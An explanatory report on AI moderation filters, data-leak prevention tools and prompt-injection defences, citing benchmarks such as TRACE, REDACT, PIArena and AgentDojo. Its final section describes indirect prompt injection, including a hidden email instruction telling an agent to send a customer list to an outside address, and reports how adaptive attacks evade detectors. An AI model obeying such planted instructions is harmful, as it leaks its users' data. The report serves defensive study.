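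Models that read a policy can also apply it unevenly. Wu and colleagues describe one case in which gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, and another in which it passed crude sexual material because it was part of a comic story. Like GovTech's judge, such a model may also give different verdicts on the same text on different runs.

### Request, response and reasoning

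A filter can check the request, the response, or the reasoning that many models write before they respond. Checking the request can stop a harmful exchange before the model does any work, but the filter has to predict what the answer would contain. A question about how burglars open windows, for example, may come from a worried homeowner. Checking the response avoids the need for prediction, but the model has to write the response first.

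Microsoft estimates that each additional checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. By default, its chat service checks only the user's latest message for the four kinds of harm. A request that is harmful only when combined with earlier messages may therefore pass, so checking the response matters more.

A model's reasoning can contain harmful detail even when its response is a refusal. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asked how to get a prohibited item past airport security, and the model worked through several methods in its reasoning before declining to help. This matters when an application shows the reasoning to users or stores it where others can read it. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the checks exclude reasoning, so a company that displays it needs another way to check it.

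Wu and colleagues published TRACE in August 2026 to measure how well guard models handle all three stages. They sampled 1,993 requests in English and Chinese. The harmful ones, many of them disguised, came from S-Eval, a public collection, and the harmless ones from WildChat, a record of real conversations with chatbots. Four models answered the requests, including two that had been altered to rarely refuse. This produced 5,000 sets of request, reasoning and response, in which 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the responses were harmful. Three large language models labelled every part by majority vote, and people reviewed the cases where the models could not quote evidence for the label, so the labels that guard models are tested against are mostly other models' judgements.

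The test covered 18 guard models. Its main measure, F1, combines precision (*P*) and detection rate (*R*) into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if precision and detection rate are both high. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard had a precision of 91.9% and a detection rate of 90.4% on requests, which gives an F1 of 91.2%. The table shows the average for all 18 models and the results of the best model at each stage.

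| Text checked | Average F1 | Best model | Its F1 | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 75.8% | PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | 66.3% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 84.3% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Response | 70.5% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 86.1% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Reasoning was the hardest to judge. WildGuard, a model from the research institute Ai2, dropped the most, from 86% on requests to 60% on reasoning. Developers have mostly trained guard models on requests and responses, which may explain much of the gap. The false-positive rates are high for a product that checks every message, but they may overstate what a company would see. Many of the harmless responses in TRACE are refusals of harmful requests, which are probably harder to classify than a routine answer about warranties.

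The models also made different kinds of errors. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged a lot of harmless text, while Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had higher miss rates than false-positive rates. Size was a poor predictor of performance across model families. The smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85% on requests, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, scored 67%. Another Alibaba model, Octopus, scored at least 80% at every stage, but its scores may be inflated because its developers had trained it on S-Eval, the source of TRACE's harmful requests.

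Guard models were much worse at identifying the kind of harm than at detecting it. Of the models that can sort requests into categories supplied by the user, gpt-oss-safeguard did best, with an F1 of 62%. PolyGuard-8B, the best model at detecting harmful requests, scored 17%. A company that wants to send threats to its security team and self-harm messages to a helpline can't rely on labels this inaccurate.

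Scores fell sharply when users disguised their requests. Under the most effective of ten disguise methods, the F1 on reasoning was 39% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B and 15% for PolyGuard-8B. Good moderation scores on ordinary text therefore don't justify omitting an attack detector.

### Images, audio and video

An image and its caption may be harmful only in combination. In one of Microsoft's examples, an ordinary photo of a person with Parkinson's disease has a caption about someone who friended and unfriended the writer 45 times in 15 seconds. The caption would be harmless under most photos, but here it mocks the person's tremor. Microsoft rates the pair as medium severity. A filter that checked the photo and caption separately would probably pass both.

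AWS says Bedrock's image filter does not handle video and evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in an image, so most of a photographed page would go unchecked. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) advertises that the product blocks "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. This is the vendor's own figure for the best case.

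*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test of seven general-purpose models and eight dedicated guard models on text, images, audio and video, using almost 184,000 samples from 37 sources. When the harmful content was in a single medium, the models detected on average 90% of it in audio, 89% in images and 86% in text, but only 42% in video. Combinations of media were also difficult. In one set, the text and the image were each harmless alone but harmful together, and the average detection rate was 39%.

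The test also showed that some high detection rates meant little. Wang and colleagues replaced harmful material with blank images, silent audio and similar placeholders, which a filter should always pass. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, flagged 87% of these on average. MultiGuard, a dedicated guard model, flagged 77%, so its 98% detection rate on harmful video does not show that it can recognise harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, the two general-purpose models with the best overall scores, flagged almost none.

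Wording also caused false alarms. When Wang and colleagues paired harmless images with harmless phrases that often appear in jailbreaks, the models flagged 46% of the pairs on average. After the team trained the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard model, its score for catching jailbreaks rose by 21 points out of 100, but its score for avoiding false alarms on placeholders and jailbreak-like wording fell by 12.

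### Languages other than English

Microsoft trained and tested its four text classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many others, but that accuracy may vary. Bedrock's coverage depends on which of two tiers a customer chooses. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists only English, French and Spanish for the Classic tier. The Standard tier covers many more, but divides them into those that are "optimized and supported", such as Vietnamese, and those that are only "supported", such as Turkish, Urdu and Welsh. The labels don't include error rates, so a company with Urdu-speaking customers would have to measure the error rate itself.

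In TRACE, 17 of the 18 guard models had a higher F1 on Chinese requests than on English ones, and all 18 did better on reasoning that followed Chinese requests. However, the Chinese requests were not translations of the English ones, so they may have been easier to classify. The result also can't be extended to languages with far less training data than Chinese.

### Whose standards the filter applies

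A severity scale contains moral and political judgements. Microsoft, for example, rates the claim that physical punishment doesn't harm children as low-severity violence. Countries disagree about whether parents may smack their children, so an operator in Sweden might choose a different level from one in Texas, but a central default leaves that choice to the vendor.

Microsoft lets customers change the settings for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but only customers it has approved can remove these controls.

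One argument for central defaults is that vendors have more expertise than many of their customers. A garden shop with ten employees is unlikely to write a good self-harm policy, and even less likely to test one. A vendor can test one taxonomy on far more examples than any single customer could collect. Defaults also protect people who could be harmed but have no connection to the customer. A vendor sells to thousands of companies and can't assume that all of them are careful or well-intentioned.

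The case for customer-written policies is that the right decision depends on how the content is used. A crime publisher, a hospital and a primary school need different rules for the same description of a stabbing. Microsoft partly accepts this, since it advises customers with educational, medical or creative content to consider whether they need a custom policy.

Central standards are also least reliable on questions where people disagree. Wang and colleagues compared four of the best models in Omni-UBench by category. The models' average accuracy was about 90% on crime and fraud, 73% on unlicensed professional advice and 55% on other sensitive topics, such as ethics and politics. The test's labels are judgements too, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. That also weakens the case for a single default, because a vendor can't train a filter to give the right answer if people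 don't agree on what it is.

A company that writes its own policy is responsible for the result. A badly drafted rule can block or allow the wrong thing in every conversation. TRACE and Omni-UBench each applied one taxonomy throughout, so they did not test how faithfully models follow an unusual policy. It is sensible for the vendor to set minimum restrictions on harms that almost everyone condemns, such as the sexual abuse of children, and for customers to decide the rest. Under this arrangement, denied topics carry little risk to outsiders because they can only add prohibitions. A policy that relaxes the vendor's defaults needs more testing, because its mistakes can let harmful content through.

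## How do the products stop confidential data from leaking?

Data-leak prevention often depends on who will read a text, while a moderation filter can classify most texts without that information. A customer list, for example, is harmless in the sales department but a leak almost anywhere else. An employee may send the list to an outside AI service, or the company's own AI application may reveal it to a user who should not see it, because the application retrieved it from a database or the model learned it in training.

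Products have to check the text an employee sends to an outside AI tool before it leaves the company, often in the employee's browser. To stop a model from revealing confidential data, they usually scan its answer. Both checks use mostly the same detection methods, which also apply when an injected instruction makes an agent send data to an outsider.

### How often employees send data to AI services

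Most figures on data leaks come from vendors that sell protection against them. Netskope, one such vendor, found that the average organisation recorded 223 incidents a month of users sending sensitive data to AI applications, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. In the top quarter of organisations, the figure was 2,100. If a quarter of organisations had that many, the mean would be at least 525, so 223 is presumably a median. Netskope also found that 47% of people who use generative AI at work do so at least partly through personal accounts, which their employers don't manage.

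Vendors disagree about which kind of sensitive data employees send most. Harmonic Security's *GenAI in the Enterprise* covers more than three million prompts and uploads from July to September 2025. Of the sensitive uploads, 57% were business and legal material, such as merger documents and financial projections, and another 25% were technical data, including source code and passwords. Netskope found that regulated data (personal, financial and health information) made up 54% of violations. The two vendors have different customers, and each can count only what its own detector recognises.

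A survey avoids that problem, although its results depend on what people admit and what they consider sensitive. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, and the security company CybSafe polled 6,500 people in seven countries. 43% said they share sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

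Some widely repeated figures on how many employees leak data to AI tools are unreliable. The headline of People Matters' *77% of employees share company secrets on ChatGPT* cites the vendor LayerX, but the article gives 77% as ChatGPT's share of companies' language model use. It reports that nearly one in five employees paste data into AI tools, and that more than half of those pastes include company information. *77% of Employees Leak Data via ChatGPT, Report Finds* (Underhill, 2025) repeats the headline's claim. The practice is clearly common, but nobody has published a dependable rate.

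### Patterns and checksums

The simplest method looks for data with a fixed format. A US social security number has three digits, two digits and four digits, usually with hyphens between them, and a short pattern can describe that exactly. Payment cards are harder because many harmless numbers also have 16 digits. Their last digit, however, is a check digit, which the card issuer calculates from the others. A detector can repeat the calculation, known as the Luhn check:

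1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111 is a standard number for testing payment software. Doubling the 4 and seven of the 1s gives 8 + (7 × 2) = 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

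The Luhn check catches any single wrong digit, but one random number in ten passes by chance. If the garden shop gave its orders random 16-digit numbers, a detector that relied on it would mistake a tenth of them for cards. Many products therefore also look for nearby words such as "card" or "payment".

Cisco's security division has trained a small language model to judge the context. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes its rules for detecting personally identifiable information (PII). The model should flag the test number after "My credit card number is" but not after "Your order number is". It should also flag a number that someone presents as a card number even if it fails the Luhn check, because a card number with one typing error still reveals 15 correct digits. A detector that required a valid checksum would miss it.

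### Names and addresses

Names have no check digit or fixed format, so most products find them with named-entity recognition, in which a language model labels the words that refer to people, places, organisations or dates. In "Rose May ordered a rose in May", the model has to label the first two words as a person, the second "rose" as none of these and the second "May" as a date. The model works like an attack classifier, except that it labels every token instead of giving the whole text one score. It then joins neighbouring tokens with the same label into a single name.

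Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft originally developed, combines the two methods. It uses patterns for emails, card numbers and other structured data, and by default a model from the spaCy software library for names and places. It returns a list of findings, each with a type and a position in the text.

In *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026), a Halmstad University study, the spaCy model often missed the end of a name when the text had no punctuation. For example, it labelled all of "Kimberly Snyder DVM dob" as one person, including the veterinary degree and the abbreviation for date of birth. This error does little harm if the product masks the whole phrase, but it matters more if the product needs the exact name to look up a customer.

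### Known records, documents and keys

A company can also search for data it already knows is confidential. In exact matching, it exports a table of records, such as customers' account numbers, and converts each number into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input but hard to reverse. The product stores only the hashes. When an employee writes a prompt, the product hashes every string that could be an account number and checks for a match among the stored hashes.

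A match is strong evidence because the number belongs to a real customer, but short values can match by coincidence. If a customer's number is 2026, every mention of the year will match, so the rule should require a second detail from the same record, such as the surname.

To fingerprint a confidential document, the product splits the text into overlapping runs of words, hashes each run and stores the hashes. With runs of five words, a 100-word contract clause has 96 runs. If an employee pastes the clause into a longer prompt, all 96 match. If the employee changes one word in the middle, 91 still match, so the product can still recognise the clause. A summary in different words may share no runs with the original. Fingerprints can cause false alarms when a confidential contract contains standard clauses that appear in thousands of public contracts.

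Passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other services need their own scanner. Moore (2026), in *The risks of AI spread faster*, reports that workers are giving AI tools their logins and passwords to make their jobs easier. Many services issue keys with a fixed length and a recognisable beginning, which a pattern can find. For other keys, a scanner can measure how random a string looks by its entropy:

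*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of 20 different characters has an entropy of log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits per character, while a row of 20 hyphens has an entropy of 0. The scanner flags long strings with high entropy. It also flags harmless random strings, such as automatically generated file names, and misses passwords made from ordinary words.

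General tools for detecting personal data may not cover keys. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which presents a rival to Presidio, lists keys among the types Presidio does not cover and counts 32 keys in a test set of 1,124 queries.

### Sensitivity labels

The methods so far examine the text itself. A DLP rule can instead read a sensitivity label, which is a tag such as "Confidential" that an employee or a program has already assigned to a file or email. This makes labels the most practical way to protect a trade secret, because someone who knows the document is secret has already classified it.

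Microsoft Purview, a data-protection product, applies such rules to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. One kind of rule excludes all files and emails with a certain label. According to Microsoft, Copilot then leaves their content out of its answers but may still list them as sources. A file name like "Closure of the Leeds office" would therefore reveal confidential information. A second kind of rule checks the text of the prompt for types of data such as card or passport numbers. If it finds any, Copilot either doesn't answer or answers without searching the web, depending on the rule.

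Both kinds of rule have gaps. The label rule covers emails only if they were sent on or after 1 January 2025, and it does not cover calendar invitations. The prompt rule examines only what the employee types, so it won't find a card number in a file uploaded with the prompt. At first, label rules covered stored files only in Microsoft's cloud storage. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft notice extending them to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location, including an employee's own computer.

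A label also does nothing until a rule refers to it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" while no Copilot rule reads that label. Unlabeled files are a larger problem, since employees forget to add labels. Microsoft plans a rule for Cowork, one of its AI tools, that would exclude unlabeled files and emails if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date. Even when a file is labeled correctly, the label does not carry over to a paragraph that an employee copies into a chatbot.

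### Blocking, masking and replacement

Once a product finds confidential data, it can block the text, mask the data or replace it. Suppose an employee of the garden shop asks an outside chatbot, "Tell Maria Lopez that we have refunded her card, 4111 1111 1111 1111."

| Action | What the chatbot receives |
|---|---|
| Block | Nothing |
| Mask | Tell [NAME] that we have refunded her card, [CARD NUMBER]. |
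| Replace | Tell PERSON_1 that we have refunded her card, CARD_1. |

Blocking is safest for this one message, but the employee still has to write the letter and may turn to a personal account, where the company has no control. Masking lets the chatbot write the letter, and the employee fills in the name and number afterwards. Masking works badly when a text mentions several people. If Maria Lopez and her neighbour both become [NAME], the model can't tell which one gets the refund.

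Reversible replacement solves this by giving each person a separate placeholder. Vendors call these placeholders tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens that a language model reads. The product keeps a table in which PERSON_1 stands for Maria Lopez and CARD_1 for her card number. When the chatbot answers "Dear PERSON_1", the product looks up the placeholder and shows the employee "Dear Maria Lopez". *SurrogateShield* also replaces the original details with stand-ins and restores the originals in the answer. A realistic stand-in, such as "Anna Novak", makes the text more natural than a code does.

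Replacement has drawbacks too. The table contains all the confidential data the product replaced, so it needs strong protection, as do any copies of prompts in the product's logs. Restoration can fail if the model changes a placeholder, for example by translating it. Some tasks also need the real values. For example, a model can't check whether a postcode matches a city if both have been replaced.

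None of these actions removes data the detector missed. If the product recognises the card number but not the name, the chatbot still receives Maria Lopez's name and the fact that she got a refund.

### How accurately the tools find personal data

Zafar and Nowaczyk tested three tools on invented personal data in English. One set had 100 tidy texts, with normal punctuation and capital letters. The other had 560 messy texts, with typing errors, abbreviations, missing punctuation or a mixture of languages. The table gives the detection rates for Presidio and for Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose language model that the researchers asked to list the personal data in each text. The third tool was the spaCy model that Presidio uses for names and places, so its results for those two types matched Presidio's exactly.

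| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| IP address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Date of birth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Email address | 100% | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Phone number | 80% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Person's name | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
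| Location | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |

Pattern matching worked best on data with a rigid format. Presidio found every social security number, even in untidy text, but its detection rate for card numbers fell because unusual spacing broke the pattern. Qwen was better at detecting phone numbers in unusual formats, but often mistook card numbers for social security numbers. A product that masks both would still hide the card number, but the mistake matters if the company blocks one type and only logs the other.

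The results for locations probably understate how well the tools perform. Many of the towns were invented, such as "Salaston", and a model is more likely to recognise a real one such as Stockholm. Qwen also tended to treat the town as part of a street address, which counted as a miss even though masking the address would have hidden the town. But the test counted a finding as correct if it overlapped with the real item at all, so a tool could get full credit for finding half a name.

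A product can have a high detection rate and still raise many false alarms. Presidio found every date of birth in the messy texts, but only 49% of the items it labelled as dates of birth were correct, because it flagged almost anything that looked like a date. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), one version of Presidio found 75% of the personal data in tutoring sessions, but only 25% of the items it flagged were personal data, because ordinary numbers in a maths problem look like identifiers.

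*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, in which researchers at the software company ServiceNow compared five detectors on 1,000 AI-generated records in 25 languages. The records contained 51 types of personal data, including religion, health and criminal history. Presidio found 23% of the items that appeared in full and only 2% of those that appeared in part, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. It found 7% of the most sensitive items. Two general-purpose models did far better. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial items and 74% of the most sensitive ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% and 77%.

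Presidio scored low partly because it has no pattern for a person's religion and many of the records were not in English. The general-purpose models' scores may be too high because, as Vats and colleagues point out, AI-generated text may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real documents do.

A general-purpose model has other problems besides its cost and delay. On 14 of Zafar and Nowaczyk's 560 messy texts, Qwen's output was too badly formed for the software to read. An application that treated such output as "nothing found" would release everything in those texts. And if an outside company runs the model, checking a text for confidential data means sending that company the data. Businesses can avoid sending the data out by running smaller models on their own computers.

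Combining tools should help, since they tend to miss different things. Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running pattern matching, a name-recognition model and a language model in parallel and merging their findings. The combination would miss only what all three miss, but it would also include the false alarms from all three.

Results for the same tool vary greatly between tests. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio scored highest overall of the tools tested, but its F1 was only 14% and it found none of 23 card numbers. That test required the tool to mark the exact start and end of each item. Invented card numbers also often fail the Luhn check, which may explain some of the misses.

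A detector's score can depend heavily on how the test defines personal data. One public test set contains the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" and labels the code as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel the set so that an item counted only if the context made its type clear. Cisco's detector then found 92% of the social security numbers. Scored against the original labels, the same output found only 24%. Cisco wrote the new definition and trained its detector on it, so the new labels favour its product. Buyers should ask how each test defined the types of data before comparing scores.

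Detection also varies by language. Cisco's detector found 98% or more of the clear cases of card, social security and tax numbers in English, German, French, Italian and Dutch, and 97% in Spanish, but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

### Why trade secrets and paraphrases are hard to find

A detector can recognise a card number from the text alone, by its length, its check digit and often the word "card" beside it. A trade secret is harder to detect because it looks like any other sentence. For example, "The new mower will cost £299" is confidential in March, while a garden shop is planning its launch, but public in May, when the price is on a poster in the shop's window. A detector that reads only the text cannot determine whether the price is still confidential.

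This gap is serious if Harmonic Security is right that most sensitive uploads are business and legal documents. A company can describe its secrets to a language model, as it would write a moderation policy, and ask the model to flag any mention of the May launch. That can work for a short list of projects, but the description is itself confidential and has to change whenever a secret becomes public.

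Exact matching and fingerprints miss paraphrased text because they compare words. Comparing embeddings, as some attack detectors do, can recognise the same content in different words. But a confidential plan to launch a lawnmower and a public article about lawnmower prices may also have similar embeddings, so a similarity threshold low enough to catch most paraphrases will flag a lot of ordinary work.

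Confidential information can also be inferred from an answer that contains no confidential text for a filter to match. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant which meetings the Leeds office has next week. The assistant lists a meeting with all staff, one with the landlord and one with a lawyer who specialises in redundancies. Each entry is harmless on its own, but together they suggest that the office is closing. The closure need not appear in any stored document, and a filter that checks one item at a time would find nothing wrong. The tests of personal-data detection do not measure this kind of leak. The closest cases are the partial names and numbers in *REDACT*, which are much easier to detect because some of the original characters remain.

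### Why a filter cannot replace access rights

When an assistant uses company documents to answer questions, whether an answer leaks data depends on who is asking. The payroll manager can properly be told "Maria earns £52,000 a year", but telling one of Maria's colleagues would be a leak. A filter that checks only the sentence must block it for both people or allow it for both.

The application enforces access rights before the model answers, by retrieving only from documents the user may open. If an employee can't open the file containing a colleague's salary, the salary never enters the prompt, and the model can't reveal it however the employee words the question. A filter that examines the finished answer, by contrast, has to catch every attempt. If it caught 95% of attempts to extract a salary, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding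 at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Checking user permissions works only for data that the application retrieves. If a company trains a model on its personnel files, the information becomes part of the model's weights, which are the same for every employee regardless of their permissions. Confidential records that only some users may see should therefore stay in a database and out of the training data.

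According to Microsoft, Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who wrote it, so a document can appear in an answer only if that person may open it. But many companies grant far too much access. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports security experts' warnings about how much employees are already allowed to see. A redundancy plan in an open folder may go unnoticed for years because nobody knows where to look, but an assistant that searches every folder the user can open can find it in seconds.

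A fault in early 2026 affected Copilot's DLP rules but not its access rights. Customers first reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, despite DLP rules against it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which blamed a code error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February. In a statement reported in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the company confirmed the fault and said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

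By that account, the damage was limited because users had written the emails themselves. Still, the companies had decided that Copilot should not process those emails, and the rule did not work for at least several days. Office 365 IT Pros notes that the error should have been easy to find in testing, since every confidential email a user sends ends up in Sent Items. If the labels had been the only control preventing employees from reaching each other's email through Copilot, the same error could have exposed that email to colleagues.

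Access rights do little about the first route, however. The payroll manager needs to see every salary, and those permissions don't stop the manager from pasting the whole list into an outside chatbot. To prevent that, the company depends on a detector, a label or the manager's own judgement.

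## What changes when the AI reads outside documents and uses tools?

Access rights limit what an AI agent can open, but they don't stop a stranger's text from influencing what it does. Suppose the manager of the garden shop asks an agent to summarise the day's email. The agent has the manager's permissions, so it can also open the customer list and send messages. One of the 40 emails looks like a supplier's quote but contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent follows it, it breaks no access rule, because the manager is allowed to open the list and send email.

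Security products can scan the emails before the model reads them, mark them as outside text, compare the agent's actions with the manager's request, or inspect each tool call before it runs.

### Why indirect injection is hard to detect

Detection is harder partly because outside documents can be long. A hidden instruction might take up 20 words of an otherwise legitimate 10,000-word inbox. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences against instructions planted in texts from 13 datasets. In short passages, an attack that combined several known tricks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 0% with either PIGuard or the 2024 version of Meta's Prompt Guard. In long government reports, the same kind of attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 83% with Prompt Guard and 72% with PIGuard. The detectors may have stopped before reaching the planted instructions,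 since Geng and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and may not have followed Meta's advice to split long texts.

Ordinary documents also contain many instructions, such as requests to confirm orders, pay invoices and forward files, and the wording alone doesn't show which ones are attacks. One of Microsoft's examples of an attack is a document that asks for a company blog post announcing a security breach, but a real security manager might make the same request.

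Some attacks contain no instruction for a detector to find. If the supplier's email gives a false price, the agent will put that price in the summary the manager asked for, and a detector can't determine from the text alone whether the price is true. Geng and colleagues tested this kind of attack with documents that contained false answers to users' questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence, 81% with PIGuard and 74% with Prompt Guard.

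### Scanning documents and tool results

Microsoft's Prompt Shields has one mode for what the user types and another for documents, emails and web pages from third parties. According to Microsoft, the document mode can scan both the user's input and the results that tools return. It looks for commands to falsify information, steal or delete data, gain access to systems, commit fraud or spread malware, among other things. In the inbox example, Prompt Shields scans the 40 messages from the email tool before the model reads them.

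The operator can set Prompt Shields to block the text or only annotate it, as with the moderation filters. Blocking all 40 messages would stop the attack but leave the manager without a summary. An application that submits each email separately could leave out only the suspicious one.

Microsoft warns that *Prompt Shields* may miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts. Microsoft trained and tested it in the same eight languages as its moderation filters. To reduce false alarms, the company suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning. That would be risky for an inbox, because an attacker who takes over a supplier's email account can write from a trusted address.

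Geng and colleagues tested four other detectors and four defences that work differently, but not Prompt Shields. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets. The usefulness score measures how well the application does its normal job when there is no attack. The plain attack is the unwanted instruction alone, while the adaptive attacker changes the wording in response to the defence.

| Defence | How it works | Usefulness | Plain attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
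|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 56% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 66% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 72% | 27% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 55% | 26% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | Detector | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspicious text | 74% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspicious text | 63% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspicious text | 74% | 50% | 92% |
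| SecAlign++ | Retrains the model | 58% | 4% | 21% |

None of the eight both kept the application useful and withstood the adaptive attacker. Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack, but it flagged so much harmless text that the application was nearly useless. PISanitizer did well until the attacker adapted. Geng also led the development of PISanitizer, so its poor result does not reflect testers favouring their own work.

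These results came from a small model with 4 billion parameters. In a separate comparison without defences, the plain attack succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of detector.

### What false alarms do to an agent

In a chat, a false alarm blocks one answer, but in an agent it can stop a long task halfway. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test tasks that average 28.5 tool calls each. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 25% of harmless tasks of that length (1 − 0.99²⁸·⁵).

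The most common test for this problem is *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates agents that do banking, plan travel, handle office work and use Slack. The tester plants an instruction in the data a tool returns, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmark also measures usefulness, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes without an attack.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. Its own injection detector cut attack success from 58% to 8%, but usefulness fell from 83% to 41%. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar loss of usefulness with a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but usefulness fell by about 35 points, from 89.5% to 54.4%, and an adaptive attack still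 succeeded 8.2% of the time.

These results help explain why two tests of PIGuard seem to conflict. Liu found that it caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo attacks when false positives were limited to 1%. Geng and colleagues found that, with its default threshold, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 42% to 15%. The default threshold probably flags far more text than Liu's, including harmless text.

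Guards don't always cause such large losses. *CT0* (2026) reports a small test with 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks on each. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the harmless tasks, and 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. With a guard called S1, only 4 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 13 harmless tasks. When S2, the model that ran the agent, also served as the guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. Fixed patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

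### Marking outside text

If the scan misses the hidden instruction, the application can still mark the emails as coming from outside. Microsoft calls this spotlighting. Its service converts documents into base-64, a code that represents every three bytes of text as four characters. For example, "lawnmower" becomes "bGF3bm1vd2Vy". A capable model can decode the emails and summarise them, but they look different from the manager's request, which stays in ordinary English. The service encodes the hidden instruction along with the rest of the emails, so the model should treat it as part of the material to summarise.

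Spotlighting doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore the instruction. It also increases the number of characters in the text by a third. The number of tokens can grow by more than that, because a common word that is normally one token may become several when encoded. Long documents may then exceed the model's input limit. Microsoft also warns that the model sometimes mentions the encoding in its answer, which would confuse a manager who only asked for a summary. The feature is in preview and off by default.

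Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simpler form of spotlighting, which puts special characters around tool results instead of encoding them. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 58% to 42%, but usefulness also fell from 83% to 72%. Repeating the user's request in the prompt worked better, cutting attack success to 28% without reducing usefulness. Neither method helped on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Microsoft's encoded version might do better, since it changes the text far more.

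### Comparing the agent's actions with the request

After a model reads outside content such as emails, a product can check what it does next. Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall does this with two tools. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, and CodeShield looks for security flaws in code the agent writes. A third tool, Prompt Guard 2, scans incoming text.

AlignmentCheck uses Llama 4 Maverick, a large general-purpose model, to check the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output against the original request. If these no longer fit the request, LlamaFirewall stops the agent. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* illustrates this with a travel agent that reads a manipulated review site. In the inbox example, Prompt Guard 2 would first scan the 40 emails. If it missed the hidden line, the agent might start to open the customer list and write to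 an outside address. AlignmentCheck could catch this by recognising that summarising email doesn't involve sending anyone a customer list, without having to find 20 suspicious words among 10,000.

Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo with ten language models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time. Prompt Guard 2 alone reduced this to 7.5%, according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), and the full system reduced it to 1.7%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of Meta's paper. Task completion fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, a relative drop of about 10%.

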